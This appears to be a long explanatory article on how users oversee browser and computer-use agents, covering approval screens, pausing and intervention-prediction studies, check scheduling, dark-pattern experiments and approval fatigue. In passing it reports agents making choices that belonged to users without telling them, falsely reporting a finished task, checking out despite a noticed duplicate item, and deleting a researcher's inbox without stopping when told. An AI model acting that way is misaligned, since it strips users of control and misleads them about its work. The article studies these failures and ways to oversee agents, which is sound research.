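If ChatGPT gets stuck, it asks the user to take over, and users can also request a link that gives them control. Taking over didn't always work in August 2026. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, the reviewer took over on an iPhone and got past a CAPTCHA after several attempts, but at other times the interface froze and the reviewer couldn't take over.

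ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI introduced on November 13, 2026, has the company's most detailed approval screen. Wallet lets a "dot", an agent that keeps working on a user's goals between conversations, pay for things. Before each purchase, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan. A shopper could catch an agent about to charge the groceries to a work card. OpenAI doesn't list the delivery slot among the details shown, so the shopper might still approve an order for the wrong day.

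When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it also introduced monitoring for cases in which the agent may have misunderstood its instructions. ChatGPT may then pause or stop the conversation so that the user can decide what to do. This could in principle catch a misreading before it leads to an irreversible action, but the release note includes no figures on how often it does.

Google leaves the final click on the "buy" button to the user. Anthropic lets users of Claude's Chrome extension choose how closely to supervise it. In manual mode, Claude asks before each action and the user chooses "Allow" or "Deny". In automatic mode, Claude reviews its own actions and blocks those it considers unsafe. A third mode skips both approvals and automatic checks.

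Anthropic advises users of the automatic mode to stay close or consider switching to manual approval for work that involves money, messages or important files. The automatic check looks for unsafe actions, so it can miss a safe but unwanted purchase, such as thin oat milk. Manual mode gives the shopper a chance to stop that purchase, but only after they approve a long series of harmless clicks.

In a preview feature of Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building business agents, an agent that needs help can email a designated reviewer with its question, a link to its activity and a deadline. The reviewer can type in missing information as well as answer yes or no. If nobody replies in time, the task stops.

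A text box is a simple way to let people state a preference, provided the agent asks for one. A model decides when to ask, so it may miss cases where a person would want the agent to pause. Microsoft warns customers of this and tells them not to rely on the feature as a fail-safe.

### Checking the final answer

When Magentic-UI finishes, it shows a written answer and any files it has made. The user can open each step to see the actions and screenshots, or ask a follow-up question. If answering it requires more browsing, the Orchestrator makes a new plan that takes the earlier work into account.

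The final answer is a good point to deal with preferences that users discover only when they see the options. If the agent has collected five suits, the user can reject them all, explain what is wrong and ask for more, losing only time. The user can also learn about unfamiliar conditions, such as the several types of coffee capsule, if the answer mentions them. But for a purchase or a sent email, the final answer comes too late to prevent a mistake.

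Checking an answer can take effort. If the agent lists five recipes, for example, the user can't tell from the list that the site has a sixth. One participant noticed that a recipe was missing but decided that five were "probably good enough". Another saw that the agent hadn't taken the aquarium's prices from the official website and chose to trust them anyway.

An agent may also wrongly report that it has finished. OpenAI tells Wallet users that their approval doesn't confirm an order and that they should look for the merchant's own confirmation. For the groceries, that would be the email with the delivery date.

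### Saving a plan for next time

After a successful run, the user can ask Magentic-UI to learn a plan from it. A language model reads the record of the run, including the user's messages, and writes a shorter plan for similar tasks. It is instructed to keep useful details, such as web addresses and buttons, and to leave out the final answer. The user can inspect and edit the saved plan, run it again, or attach it to a new request.

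If the shopper told the agent to choose an evening slot and the thicker milk, both instructions could go into the saved plan, so a three-second request might be enough next week. The shopper only has to correct the agent, whereas ALLOY needs a demonstration of the whole task. OpenAI's Record & Replay is closer to ALLOY. It turns one demonstration on a Mac into a skill that the Codex agent can reuse, according to the *ChatGPT Business* release notes from June 2026.

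Mozannar and colleagues didn't test saved plans in their user study, because each session lasted only an hour. Magentic-UI also saves plans for particular tasks rather than a general record of the user's preferences. If the shopper orders from a different grocer, the agent won't have the preference for thicker milk unless someone attaches the old plan or the software retrieves it.

A saved plan can also go out of date. An instruction to choose Thursday evening is helpful most weeks but wrong when the shopper is on vacation. Magentic-UI shows the plan again before a new run so the shopper can change it, though someone who has accepted the same plan ten times may not read it closely.

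## Deciding when to stop and ask

An agent often asks for approval after it has made a choice, such as which milk to buy, and the user takes over only if they notice a problem. The agent could instead decide when to stop and ask.

An agent may need to stop for two reasons. *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes a phone agent with a separate action for each. If the instruction leaves out details, such as which milk to order, the agent asks for all of them in one question and continues once the user answers. If the next step has a consequence that only the user may accept, such as a payment or a deletion, the agent stops at that screen and hands control to the user.

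Questions also take up the user's time, so an agent shouldn't ask about everything. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) withholds information that agents need and measures whether they notice. Suppose an agent asks 50 questions and uncovers four of a task's five gaps. Its *recall*, the share of gaps it finds, is 80%. Its *precision*, the share of questions that uncover a gap, is 8%. The benchmark scores this agent at 14.5%, the harmonic mean of the two.

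Current agents seldom ask questions, and when they do, they often ask about the wrong thing. In the *PersonaCUABench* test (October 2026), simulated users left some requirements unsaid, mostly when they wanted information. On those tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%. Across all models and tasks, only 24% of the 609 questions were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already stated.

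Agents that asked about a missing requirement didn't always meet it afterward. They did so in 10 of 33 cases on information tasks and 14 of 20 on tasks that involved taking an action. The simulated user caused some of the failures, because 9% of its answers contradicted the task.

### Noticing a choice that belongs to the user

A person who can't see the screen has little chance of noticing a choice the agent skips. In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) had four blind or low-vision people use a browser agent for a week on their own tasks. The participants made 576 requests that the agent could in principle carry out. It reported finishing 484 of them, but only 189 of those were right.

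In 113 of the others, the agent made a mistake. In the remaining 182, it made a choice that the user should have made. In 107 of these, the request left out a detail, such as the date of a flight. In the other 75, several options fit the request. One participant asked for the cheapest sweetened sparkling water, and the agent picked one of several at the same price without mentioning that they had different flavors and ratings.

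Choices the agent made for users spoiled more tasks than plain mistakes did. Interviews about some of these tasks showed that participants had been unaware of the alternatives 95% of the time. They still liked the agent because it took 42 seconds per task, compared with 217 seconds for a screen reader alone.

Peng and colleagues then built Morae, a browser agent that runs on GPT-4o and decides at every step whether to pause. It works in three stages:

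1. It picks out the *critical actions*, which either carry out a preference the user has stated or reveal details the user will need. It does these first. For the sparkling water, it has to sort the products by price before it can know whether there is a tie.
2. It writes questions for itself about possible ambiguities, such as whether several products fit the request, and answers them from the request, the page and its earlier actions. Each answer is yes, no, unanswerable or unimportant. A single yes means that the user may have a choice to make.
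3. It checks whether it has collected enough detail for the user to choose. If not, it looks up the flavors and ratings. If it has, it pauses.

Morae then generates a small form for the choice, with buttons or text fields that a screen reader can handle. If the grocery shopper used Morae, it would put the usual order in the basket, find that the oat milk was out of stock, look up both substitutes and only then ask.

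Peng and colleagues tested the pauses on 256 tasks from the field study, half of which contained a choice for the user. The table compares Morae with two simpler versions of the same agent and with OpenAI's Operator. For tasks that needed a pause, success meant pausing at exactly the right step, so the first column of results doesn't show whether the agent finished the task afterwards.

| Agent | Success when a pause was needed | Success when no pause was needed | Precision | Recall |
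|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to pause when a choice is unclear | 18.0% | 33.1% | 60.0% | 18.6% |
| Questions at every step, but no critical actions | 41.1% | 27.9% | 32.6% | 57.9% |
| Morae | 65.6% | 44.8% | 59.7% | 69.8% |
| Operator | 50.8% | 55.5% | 58.7% | 59.1% |

A written instruction to pause had little effect. With questions at every step, the agent found many more of the choices, but it often stopped before it had anything useful to show the user. Doing the critical actions first nearly doubled precision.

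Morae did worse than Operator on tasks that needed no pause. By these figures, Morae does better overall only if more than about 42% of tasks contain a choice for the user. In the field study the share was 49%, excluding tasks the agent got wrong for other reasons. The margin is narrow, and all the tasks came from the same four people.

Ten other blind or low-vision people then tried nine tasks on Target, Google Calendar and Google Docs. They used Morae, Operator and TaxyAI, the agent that Morae extends.

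| | TaxyAI | Operator | Morae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Choices that matched the user's preference | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Average time | 56 s | 87 s | 129 s |
| Usefulness (1–7) | 3.2 | 5.6 | 6.5 |

All ten preferred Morae, but it differed from Operator in more than its pauses. Morae runs in the user's own browser and plays a sound for each action, while Operator streams pictures of a remote browser, which a screen reader can't read. Some of the improvement probably came from users being able to follow what the agent was doing.

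The extra 43 seconds seem worthwhile for someone who might otherwise need several minutes with a screen reader. A sighted shopper who can reorder groceries by hand in a minute would be better off without Morae, unless they could do something else while it worked.

Participants also disagreed about how often they wanted an agent to pause. One was happy for it to proceed alone but thought other blind users might want more pauses. Morae makes a yes-or-no decision at each step about whether to pause. Peng and colleagues suggest replacing this with a score and a threshold that varies with the user and the action, so that a payment would trigger a pause more readily than scrolling, as it would under Horvitz's rule.

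Blind users in a later study, *Are We There Yet?* (2026), also wanted agents to ask for missing information and confirm their assumptions before acting. Sometimes they wanted the agent only to find a hidden control or explain what had changed on the page, and then let them continue the task themselves.

### Predicting when a user will step in

Morae relies on a language model's judgment of what is ambiguous. Another approach is to record when people step in and train a model to ask at similar moments. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues collected such data for *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) using CowPilot, the extension in which a person and an agent take turns.

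Twenty people aged 20 to 30 each did ten set tasks and ten of their own. The 400 task records form the CowCorpus dataset. The agent ran on GPT-4o.

| Per task | Agent's steps | Person's steps | Agent's time | Person's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set tasks | 7.1 | 1.6 | 93.1 s | 23.9 s |
| Own tasks | 6.1 | 0.9 | 71.7 s | 13.8 s |

People spent much less time acting than the agent did, but they also had to spend time watching it. When asked whether they had finished faster with the agent than they would have without it, they gave an average rating of 4.05 out of 7, almost exactly neutral.

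Guo and colleagues found three main reasons for stepping in. The first was to correct a mistake or get the agent out of a loop. In one case, the agent chose a location filter before it had finished searching for the product.

People also stepped in when the agent went against their preferences. Sometimes it ignored a limit they had stated, such as a price under $100 for shoes. At other times, they hadn't stated the preference because they only became aware of it while watching the agent. Someone who asked for toothpaste, for example, might not think about the brand until the agent was about to choose one.

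Finally, people helped with pages the agent couldn't handle, such as ones with complicated menus or CAPTCHAs. Some took control before anything went wrong, because the agent had failed at the same task earlier and they didn't want to risk a mistake they couldn't undo.

Some people stepped in far more than others. Guo and colleagues measured how often each person intervened, how many steps they took, how late in the task they took them, and whether they gave control back. A clustering algorithm then sorted the 20 people into four groups:

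| Style | How often they stepped in | When | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely or never | – | The agent usually finished alone |
| Takeover | Seldom | Late | The person usually finished the task |
| Hands-on | Often | Fairly late | Control went back and forth |
| Collaborative | At selected moments | Earlier | The agent got control back |

A hands-on shopper might correct the agent's choice of milk, let it continue, and then correct the delivery slot. A takeover shopper might wait until the payment page and do the rest by hand. The researchers set the algorithm to find four groups, so the groups are useful descriptions of 20 people rather than evidence that users come in four types.

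The prediction task is to estimate, before each of the agent's actions, the probability

$$p(y_t = 1 \mid o_t,\; \hat a_t,\; \tau_{t-1})$$

Here $y_t$ is 1 if the user intervenes at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. The model takes as input the current page $o_t$, the agent's proposed action $\hat a_t$, and the history $\tau_{t-1}$ of earlier pages and actions. It outputs whether the agent should ask the user or continue.

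### Why accuracy misleads

Guo and colleagues trained two open models on 1,247 steps from CowCorpus and tested them on another 251. They left out the hands-off group, which had no interventions to learn from. Users had stepped in at 37 of the 251 test steps, so a model that never asks would be right at the other 214, for an accuracy of 85.3%.

The published rates can be turned back into counts, which are easier to compare:

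| Model | Interventions caught, of 37 | False alarms, of 214 | Accuracy | Timing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 0 | 85.3% | 0.000 |
| Always asks | 37 | 214 | 14.7% | 0.151 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 36 | 74.1% | 0.147 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | 59 | 68.1% | 0.262 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12 | 55 | 68.1% | 0.293 |
| Gemma 27B, untrained on this data | 34 | 188 | 23.9% | 0.187 |
| Gemma 27B, trained on this data | 8 | 8 | 85.3% | 0.303 |

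The trained Gemma model has the same accuracy as a model that never asks, because its eight correct requests and eight false alarms cancel out. It is still more useful, because half of its requests came when a user stepped in, compared with 18% of Claude's. But it missed 29 of the 37 interventions.

In the paper's main result, training raised accuracy by 61.4–63.4 percentage points. Gemma rose from 23.9% to 85.3%, and the smaller LLaVA model rose from 18.3% to 81.7%. Untrained Gemma called for a question at nearly every step, so most of its gain came from learning not to ask, and a program that never asked would have shown as large a gain.

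The best model depends on how bad a missed intervention is. Gemini caught eight more needed interventions than the trained Gemma, but raised 51 more false alarms. That tradeoff is worthwhile only if missing an intervention is more than about six times as bad for the user as asking an unnecessary question. It easily could be before a payment, but probably isn't before a click that opens a menu.

Accuracy also ignores near misses. If a user steps in at step 6, a question at step 5 is almost as good as one at step 6, while a question at step 1 is probably useless. Guo and colleagues therefore introduced the *Perfect Timing Score*. For each intervention, it is

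$$\text{PTS} = \frac{1}{\sigma(1)}\;\sigma\!\left(I - \alpha\sum_i d_i^2\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

$I$ is 1 if the model asks at exactly the step where the user intervened, and 0 otherwise. Each $d_i$ is the number of steps by which a false alarm came too early, and $\alpha$, normally 0.2, sets how heavily false alarms count. $\sigma$ maps the result to between 0 and 1, and dividing by $\sigma(1)$ makes a perfect prediction score 1.

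Suppose the model asks at the right step but also raised one false alarm. If the false alarm came one step early, the score is 0.94. If it came three steps early, the score is 0.42. (The formula as printed would give a model that never asks 0.68 instead of the 0 in the results, so the actual calculation must treat missed interventions differently.)

By this measure, the trained Gemma barely beats Claude, 0.303 to 0.293. With only 37 interventions in the test, that difference means very little. Claude's score changed much more with its setup, falling to 0.164 when the researchers switched reasoning on and to 0.149 when they included two worked examples in the prompt. The commercial models are all from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

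Learning from interventions has a more basic problem that better models won't solve. Users can step in only when they notice something. The person who wanted sparkling water would not have intervened, because they didn't know about the other flavors. A model trained on that record would learn that the agent was right to continue. The hands-off users may have been satisfied with everything the agent did or may not have been paying attention.

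### PlowPilot

Guo and colleagues also put their prediction models into a working agent, PlowPilot. It is CowPilot plus a model that determines when the agent should ask the user for input. Users no longer have to watch every step for a chance to intervene.

The researchers invited the original 20 participants back, but only four came, so they recruited 12 new people. All 16 did the same mix of set tasks and their own tasks. Their ratings on six questions, on topics such as effort, control and speed, averaged 36.8% higher than the original group's ratings of CowPilot.

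Guo and colleagues attribute the whole improvement to the new model because the underlying agent was the same. But they didn't randomly assign people to the two systems. The four who returned may have been the ones who enjoyed it the first time, and the 12 newcomers had never used CowPilot, so they couldn't compare the two.

Even if the improvement is real, well-timed questions may not explain it. The trained LLaVA model, which the researchers adapted to each style for PlowPilot, detected only 8 of the 37 interventions in the earlier test. Users may have liked an agent that interrupted them less. A fair test would randomly assign people to PlowPilot or to an agent that asks equally often at random moments, and record whether the tasks were completed correctly.

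### Scheduling checks to save time

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) treat the timing of pauses as a scheduling problem. They calculate how often a user should check the agent's work to finish sooner, instead of looking for an ambiguous page or predicting what a particular user will do.

In an initial study, eight people supervised Manus, ChatGPT Agent and Browser Use on tasks such as filling a cart with pizza ingredients. Seven disliked having to wait until the end to check the agent's work. Checking every step was no better, and one participant would rather have done the task by hand.

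When something went wrong, most people followed the same routine. Suppose the grocery agent opens the order from last month's party instead of the usual one. At the payment page, the shopper sees that the basket is wrong (*confirm*). They go back through the screenshots to find the first mistake (*diagnose*), tell the agent which order to use (*correct*), and wait while it repeats the remaining steps (*redo*). An earlier check would have left fewer steps to search and repeat.

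Zhou and colleagues turn this routine into a formula. Suppose the user has checked everything up to step $i$, and the next check comes after step $j$. The expected time to finish the task is

$$T[i,j] = c_j + P_{ij}\,V(j) + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} Q_{im}\left(\sum_{k=i+1}^{m} d_k + f_m + \sum_{k=m}^{j} r_k + V(m-1)\right)$$

$V(j)$ is the shortest expected time from step $j$ to the end, assuming that the user makes the remaining checks at the best moments. After the last step it is zero. The other terms are:

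- $c_j$ is the time the check itself takes. The user always spends this.
- $P_{ij}$ is the probability that every step since $i$ is right, which is the product of their individual success rates. In that case, the task continues from step $j$.
- $Q_{im}$ is the probability that the first mistake is at step $m$, so that every step between $i$ and $m$ is right and step $m$ is wrong.
- $d_k$ is the time to inspect step $k$. The user goes through the steps in order until they reach the mistake.
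- $f_m$ is the time to explain the correction to the agent.
- $r_k$ is the time the agent takes to repeat step $k$. It has to repeat everything from the mistake up to the check.
- $V(m-1)$ is the time still needed after that. The user has confirmed only the steps before $m$, so the repeated steps need checking again.

A computer can solve this by working backwards from the last step and storing the best next check for each starting point. Zhou and colleagues leave $f_m$ out when they place the checks, because the user has to explain each correction no matter when they find the mistake.

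### A five-step example

In the paper's example, a task has five steps with success rates of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Each check, inspection and repeated step takes one unit of time. All five steps succeed in 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 32% of runs, so a user who checks only at the end will usually find a mistake.

Zhou and colleagues report that, starting from step 1, the best times to check are after steps 2, 3 and 5. An early check makes sense because the first two steps are both right only 49% of the time.

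The check after step 3 is harder to justify. Suppose the user has just confirmed step 2. They could check after steps 3 and 5, or only after step 5. The table shows how long each plan takes until the user has either finished or dealt with the first mistake. After that, both plans continue from the same point.

| First mistake | Probability | Check after 3 and 5 | Check after 5 only |
|---|---|---|---|
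| None | 65.0% | 2 | 1 |
| Step 3 | 10.0% | 3 | 5 |
| Step 4 | 13.5% | 5 | 5 |
| Step 5 | 11.5% | 5 | 5 |

For example, if step 3 goes wrong and the user waits, they need one unit to check, one to inspect step 3, and three for the agent to repeat steps 3 to 5. With the extra check, the agent repeats only one step. But step 3 is right 90% of the time, and then the extra check gains nothing, so the average is 2.8 units with it and 2.4 without it.

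So by the paper's formula, a user who has just confirmed step 2 should next check step 5. The most likely explanation is a mix-up in numbering between the last step the user has checked and the next step the agent will run. If the formula uses the next step to run, it gives the same three numbers but a different schedule. The user checks after step 2 and then after step 5, and checks after step 3 only if step 2 was wrong and the agent had to repeat it.

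### The study with planted errors

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedules on 48 people from a university. The participants supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited an image, or played the cooking game Overcooked. The researchers fixed the agents' speed and planted the errors, such as a failure to replace an out-of-stock item. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with checks along the way and once with a single check at the end.

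| Task | Steps | Assumed success per step | Time saved by intermediate checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 17.4% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 7.5% |
| Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 15.6% |

The intermediate checks cut the average time from 265 seconds to 229, or by 13.54%. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred them and seven preferred a single check at the end. Participants made more checks, but each one took 38% less time because there were fewer steps to review.

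Intermediate checks saved about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle. When it came late, they added 4.5%, because the early checks had found nothing.

Each of these comparisons used runs with a planted error. At the success rates in the table, about a third of real runs would contain no error, and intermediate checks would only slow those down. Some other runs would contain several errors, which would make early checks more valuable. The 13.54% therefore measures how much checks help when there is one error to find, not the average saving a user could expect.

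The exact placement of the checks may not matter much. In a separate simulation, Zhou and colleagues compared their schedules with checks at random steps. The best random policies used the same number of checks as those schedules and were only slightly slower. A developer could probably get most of the benefit by choosing a sensible number of checks and spreading them out.

Participants were less reliable at judging when to check. They wanted fewer checks on easy tasks, and one thought that adding groceries to a cart needed only a check at the end. But agents often failed at shopping, so the model scheduled more checks than people expected. An agent may annoy users if it stops repeatedly during a chore they consider trivial, even if the stops save time. A short note on how often the agent gets the chore wrong might make the checks easier to accept.

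### When agents rarely fail

The success rates in the study came from 2025 agents, and the best number of checks falls as agents improve. Zhou and colleagues ran their model on a 16-step image-editing task with different per-step success rates. At 70% or below, the model placed a check after almost every step. Above 80%, the number of checks dropped sharply, and at 99% only the final check remained.

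A small change in reliability makes a large difference over a long task. If errors are independent, the chance of getting all 30 steps of a task right is:

| Success per step | All 30 steps right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 99% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, a check partway through a run would almost never find an error. At 99% per step, about one run in four still goes wrong, so a check might be worthwhile if repeating the steps takes long enough.

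Claude Opus 4.6 fully completed 44.5% of the long web tasks in Odysseys, averaging 81 steps per task, which gives a rough idea of how capable agents were in the spring of 2026. If every step had the same chance of ruining the task, this would correspond to a 99.0% success rate per step.

This calculation, like the model, assumes that a run never recovers from a mistake. Real agents sometimes detect that they have opened the wrong order and go back. If they do this often, the model schedules too many checks. The model also assumes that users find every mistake when they check, and that they lose all the time the agent spends repeating steps. In the study, the agent's running time made up 78% of the total. Users who can do other work while the agent runs lose much less of that time, but each check then interrupts their work.

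Even a very reliable agent should stop before some actions, because repeating a step doesn't undo a payment or unsend an email. Zhou and colleagues' model measures only the time a mistake takes up, and they suggest also counting money and risk, or requiring checks before high-stakes actions. A grocery agent that is 99.9% reliable at every step could skip the check after opening the last order and still ask before it pays.

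### Choices without a right answer

The formula requires every step to be either right or wrong. That works for the party order and for a product missing from a cart, but less well for one of the requests that Zhou and colleagues gave their first eight participants. The request was to book a hotel in Manhattan from July 4 to July 12 that was clean, a good deal and within walking distance of several cafes.

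Agents often picked the wrong dates, which a check would catch. But several hotels could meet the other conditions, and people would disagree about which was best. A success rate for choosing a hotel the user will like is meaningful only if the agent knows something about the user. An ordinary check wouldn't help much either, because it shows the agent's choice without the alternatives. The user might accept the hotel for the same reason Peng and colleagues' participants accepted their sparkling water.

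The user may also change their mind after seeing the hotel. They might notice that it is near Times Square and decide they want somewhere quieter. The agent then has to redo a step that was correct at the time, and it may get it wrong. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to compare walking and driving times to a university, then says halfway through that the trip starts somewhere else. An agent can acknowledge the change but leave the old starting point in the form, and report times for the wrong trip. A user who asks for a quieter hotel should therefore check that the new booking still has the right dates.

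For choices like these, the agent would do better to pause as Morae does, once it has a few good hotels to show. Zhou and colleagues suggest that their schedules could decide when systems such as Morae and Magentic-UI should pause, but they haven't built this combination. The combined system would need to estimate how much the user cares about a choice. Spending five minutes comparing hotels is worthwhile if the user will stay in one for eight nights. Few people would spend that long choosing a carton of oat milk, though the shopper who can't stand the thin kind would probably want the agent to ask.

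## How user oversight changes outcomes

A grocery agent that stops before paying gives the shopper a chance to prevent a mistake, but the shopper still has to notice it, and the groceries still have to arrive. Studies of oversight often measure only one of these three things and report it as if it covered the others.

Suppose that in 100 orders, the agent tries to pay with the shopper's work card 10 times. The shopper catches 3 of these attempts, so 7 wrong payments go through. In general, if the agent attempts $a$ bad actions and the user catches a share $c$ of them, the number that go through is

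$$h = a(1-c)$$

The shopper could add "use my own card" to the plan. If that cuts the agent's attempts at a wrong payment from 10 to 4 and the shopper still catches 30% of them, about 3 go through. A clearer approval screen might instead help the shopper catch 70% of the original 10 attempts, which also lets 3 through. A designer who knows only that total can't tell which part of the system to improve.

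The formula also doesn't measure whether the agent completes the task. If the shopper rejects the payment and the agent stops, the wrong account isn't charged, but the food doesn't arrive on Thursday.

### Four oversight strategies on live websites

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at attempts and catches separately in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*. They had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four oversight strategies, which differed in how they divided the work between the person and the agent and in the level at which the person engaged with it.

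The choice of strategy affected how many problematic actions users faced more reliably than it affected whether users corrected the ones they could see. Agents took problematic actions less often under plan-based strategies, but users' success in stopping the remaining ones didn't improve as much. In the grocery example, this would be like cutting the problematic attempts from 10 to 4 while the shopper still catches roughly 30% of them.

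Planning probably works this way because it settles some choices before the agent reaches the page where it could get them wrong. It may also prevent the obvious mistakes, leaving those a user is least likely to spot, so the catch rate could stay flat even if people were supervising more carefully.

Participants did not rate any one strategy best on every measure. The clearest differences were in trust, and they depended on the context. A company that chose a design by asking users which one they liked could therefore choose one that exposes users to more problems.

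Chen and colleagues also found that whether users stepped in depended not only on having the controls but also on recognizing in time that a moment called for their judgment. A pause button is available at every click, but it looks the same whether the click opens a menu or shares a phone number.

### Manipulative websites

Some designers deliberately make risky moments hard to recognize. *Dark patterns* are designs that steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked consent box or a false deadline. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites modeled on popular shops, social networks and video services, each with one dark pattern.

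The researchers first ran six agents on the sites without user oversight. The agents, all from 2025 or earlier, rarely recognized a dark pattern, and recognizing one didn't reliably protect the user. When one shop added an extra item to the cart, Claude 3.7 Sonnet noted the duplicate but checked out anyway. OpenAI's Operator did best, avoiding 11 of the 16 patterns and stopping to ask the user about the other five.

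Twenty-two people then did eight of the tasks on their own and supervised Operator on the other eight. They watched recordings of the agent, so they couldn't steer it. Letting the recording run counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement. The researchers didn't tell them the study was about dark patterns.

According to the paper's text, people avoided the manipulation more often in 14 of the 16 tasks when they were supervising. But the published rates show an improvement in 10 tasks, a decline in two, and no change in the other four, which everyone got right in both conditions. About 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person changes a rate by about nine percentage points, and two of the 10 improvements come from a difference of one person.

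The comparison is also between a person alone and a person with an agent, so it mixes the effect of supervising with the effect of having a careful agent. Splitting the tasks by what Operator did in the first phase helps to separate them:

| Dark pattern | Avoided by a person alone | Avoided by a person supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Consent set by default | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Trick question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
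| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Forced registration | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Disguised information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Average of the other 11 | 89.9% | 98.4% |

The improvement in the last row probably has little to do with supervision, because Operator had avoided all 11 of those patterns without help. The first five rows are more informative because they cover cases where Operator handed the decision to the user. People avoided the manipulation in 54% of these cases on average when supervising, compared with 33% when working alone, but nearly half the manipulations still succeeded under supervision.

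Some of the improvement came from people abandoning tasks, often as soon as the agent did something they didn't expect, such as moving past the terms and conditions without scrolling through them. They avoided the trap without identifying it, but they also didn't get what the task asked for. Skipping a recording has no consequences, whereas a shopper who abandons an order has to start again.

Supervision also narrowed people's attention. Several looked only at the item the agent had selected and ignored the rest of the page. One said, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of trash bags, then went back to the site and thought they might be a smaller size. Participants reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of the tasks they supervised and 59% of those they did themselves. (The gap is small, and there may have been less to notice when the agent had already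 steered around the problem.)

Blind users in the Morae field study missed alternatives that they had no quick way to see, and Tang and colleagues' participants missed alternatives even though they were on the screen. For a purchase that depends on taste, missing alternatives could matter more than the dark patterns do, because a user who looks at only one suit can miss a better one without being deceived.

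The display also increased the mental load because it put the agent's written plan in one panel and its actions in another, so people had to keep switching between them. Some stopped switching and read only the plan.

### Why people let a visible risk pass

Users who feel they checked an agent's work carefully may not have done so, and even careful users can miss a problem. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of programmers who reviewed an agent's work, distinguishes three kinds of oversight. *Perceived oversight* is how thorough and successful users think they were. *Behavioral oversight* is what they did to check the work. *Effective oversight* is whether they found and dealt with a defect that the researchers had planted. A shopper may scroll through all 23 items, feel sure about the order, and report good oversight in a satisfaction survey, yet miss that the delivery is set for the wrong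 Thursday.

People check most reliably against something they already have in mind. When the shop in Tang and colleagues' study added an extra item to the cart, 70% of the people working alone noticed and corrected it, because they knew they had wanted only one. Far fewer found information that the site had disguised. Several said they scanned for whatever "jumps out", which is sensible on most web pages but works poorly on those designed to mislead.

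User oversight is also weak when a request is familiar. Participants accepted forced registration as normal because so many sites demand an account. It was one of only two patterns that people avoided less often when supervising, even though Operator had stopped to ask about it. A pause draws users' attention to a decision, but it won't change their answer if they see nothing wrong with the request.

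Approval requests can also bias users toward agreeing, because they nearly always show the agent's decision before users have formed their own. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research on anchoring in which people agree with an AI system's decision more often if they see it first.

Users also take shortcuts when overseeing agents, including in programming. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The developers set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. Code written by agents was difficult to review, so some developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe this as efficient rather than perfect oversight.

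Some developers also took the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it would do. Doing the same with a browser agent would be risky, because Magentic-UI's agent often did more than the current step of its plan described. Chen and colleagues' results support planning as a way to prevent problems, but a user who has approved a good plan may then see less reason to watch the agent.

Putting the relevant information on the screen doesn't guarantee that anyone reads it. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Nearly two-thirds of players approved the most frequently missed threat, which looked like a routine command even though a log just above the request showed what it would really do. The exact rate doesn't carry over from a timed programming game to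 a shopping site, but users can overlook a delivery date in small type above a "Confirm" button in much the same way.

A user who notices a bad action needs a reliable way to stop the agent. Ting Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. She had typed the instruction as text for the model to follow, and no separate software enforced it.

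### Better results without better supervision

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies of CowPilot, Magentic-UI and Cocoa, a similar system, as finding that agents perform better with a person than alone. That is a fair reading of the studies' main results, but those results don't show that people were catching the agents' mistakes.

Much of the improvement with CowPilot probably came from people finishing tasks that the agent couldn't, which would have raised the completion rate even if they had never caught a plausible-looking error. The results support giving users a way to take over, but they are weak evidence that users can protect themselves from an agent that finishes and does the wrong thing.

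Users can also catch more threats and get worse results. In the scalex.dev game, 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. The others who caught every threat did so partly by refusing many commands, including safe ones. Similarly, a user who rejects every substitution a grocery agent proposes won't get the wrong milk but may not get any.

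A study of oversight needs to count both the useful actions that users block and the bad ones they let through. Yan did this in an experiment on everyday tasks and found that the agent completed most of the required actions under every oversight design. The designs differed in how many unwanted actions the agent also carried out.

### Habitual approval

The largest published set of approval figures comes from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. Anthropic published the figure in August to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with an automated check, so it had a reason to make manual approval look bad.

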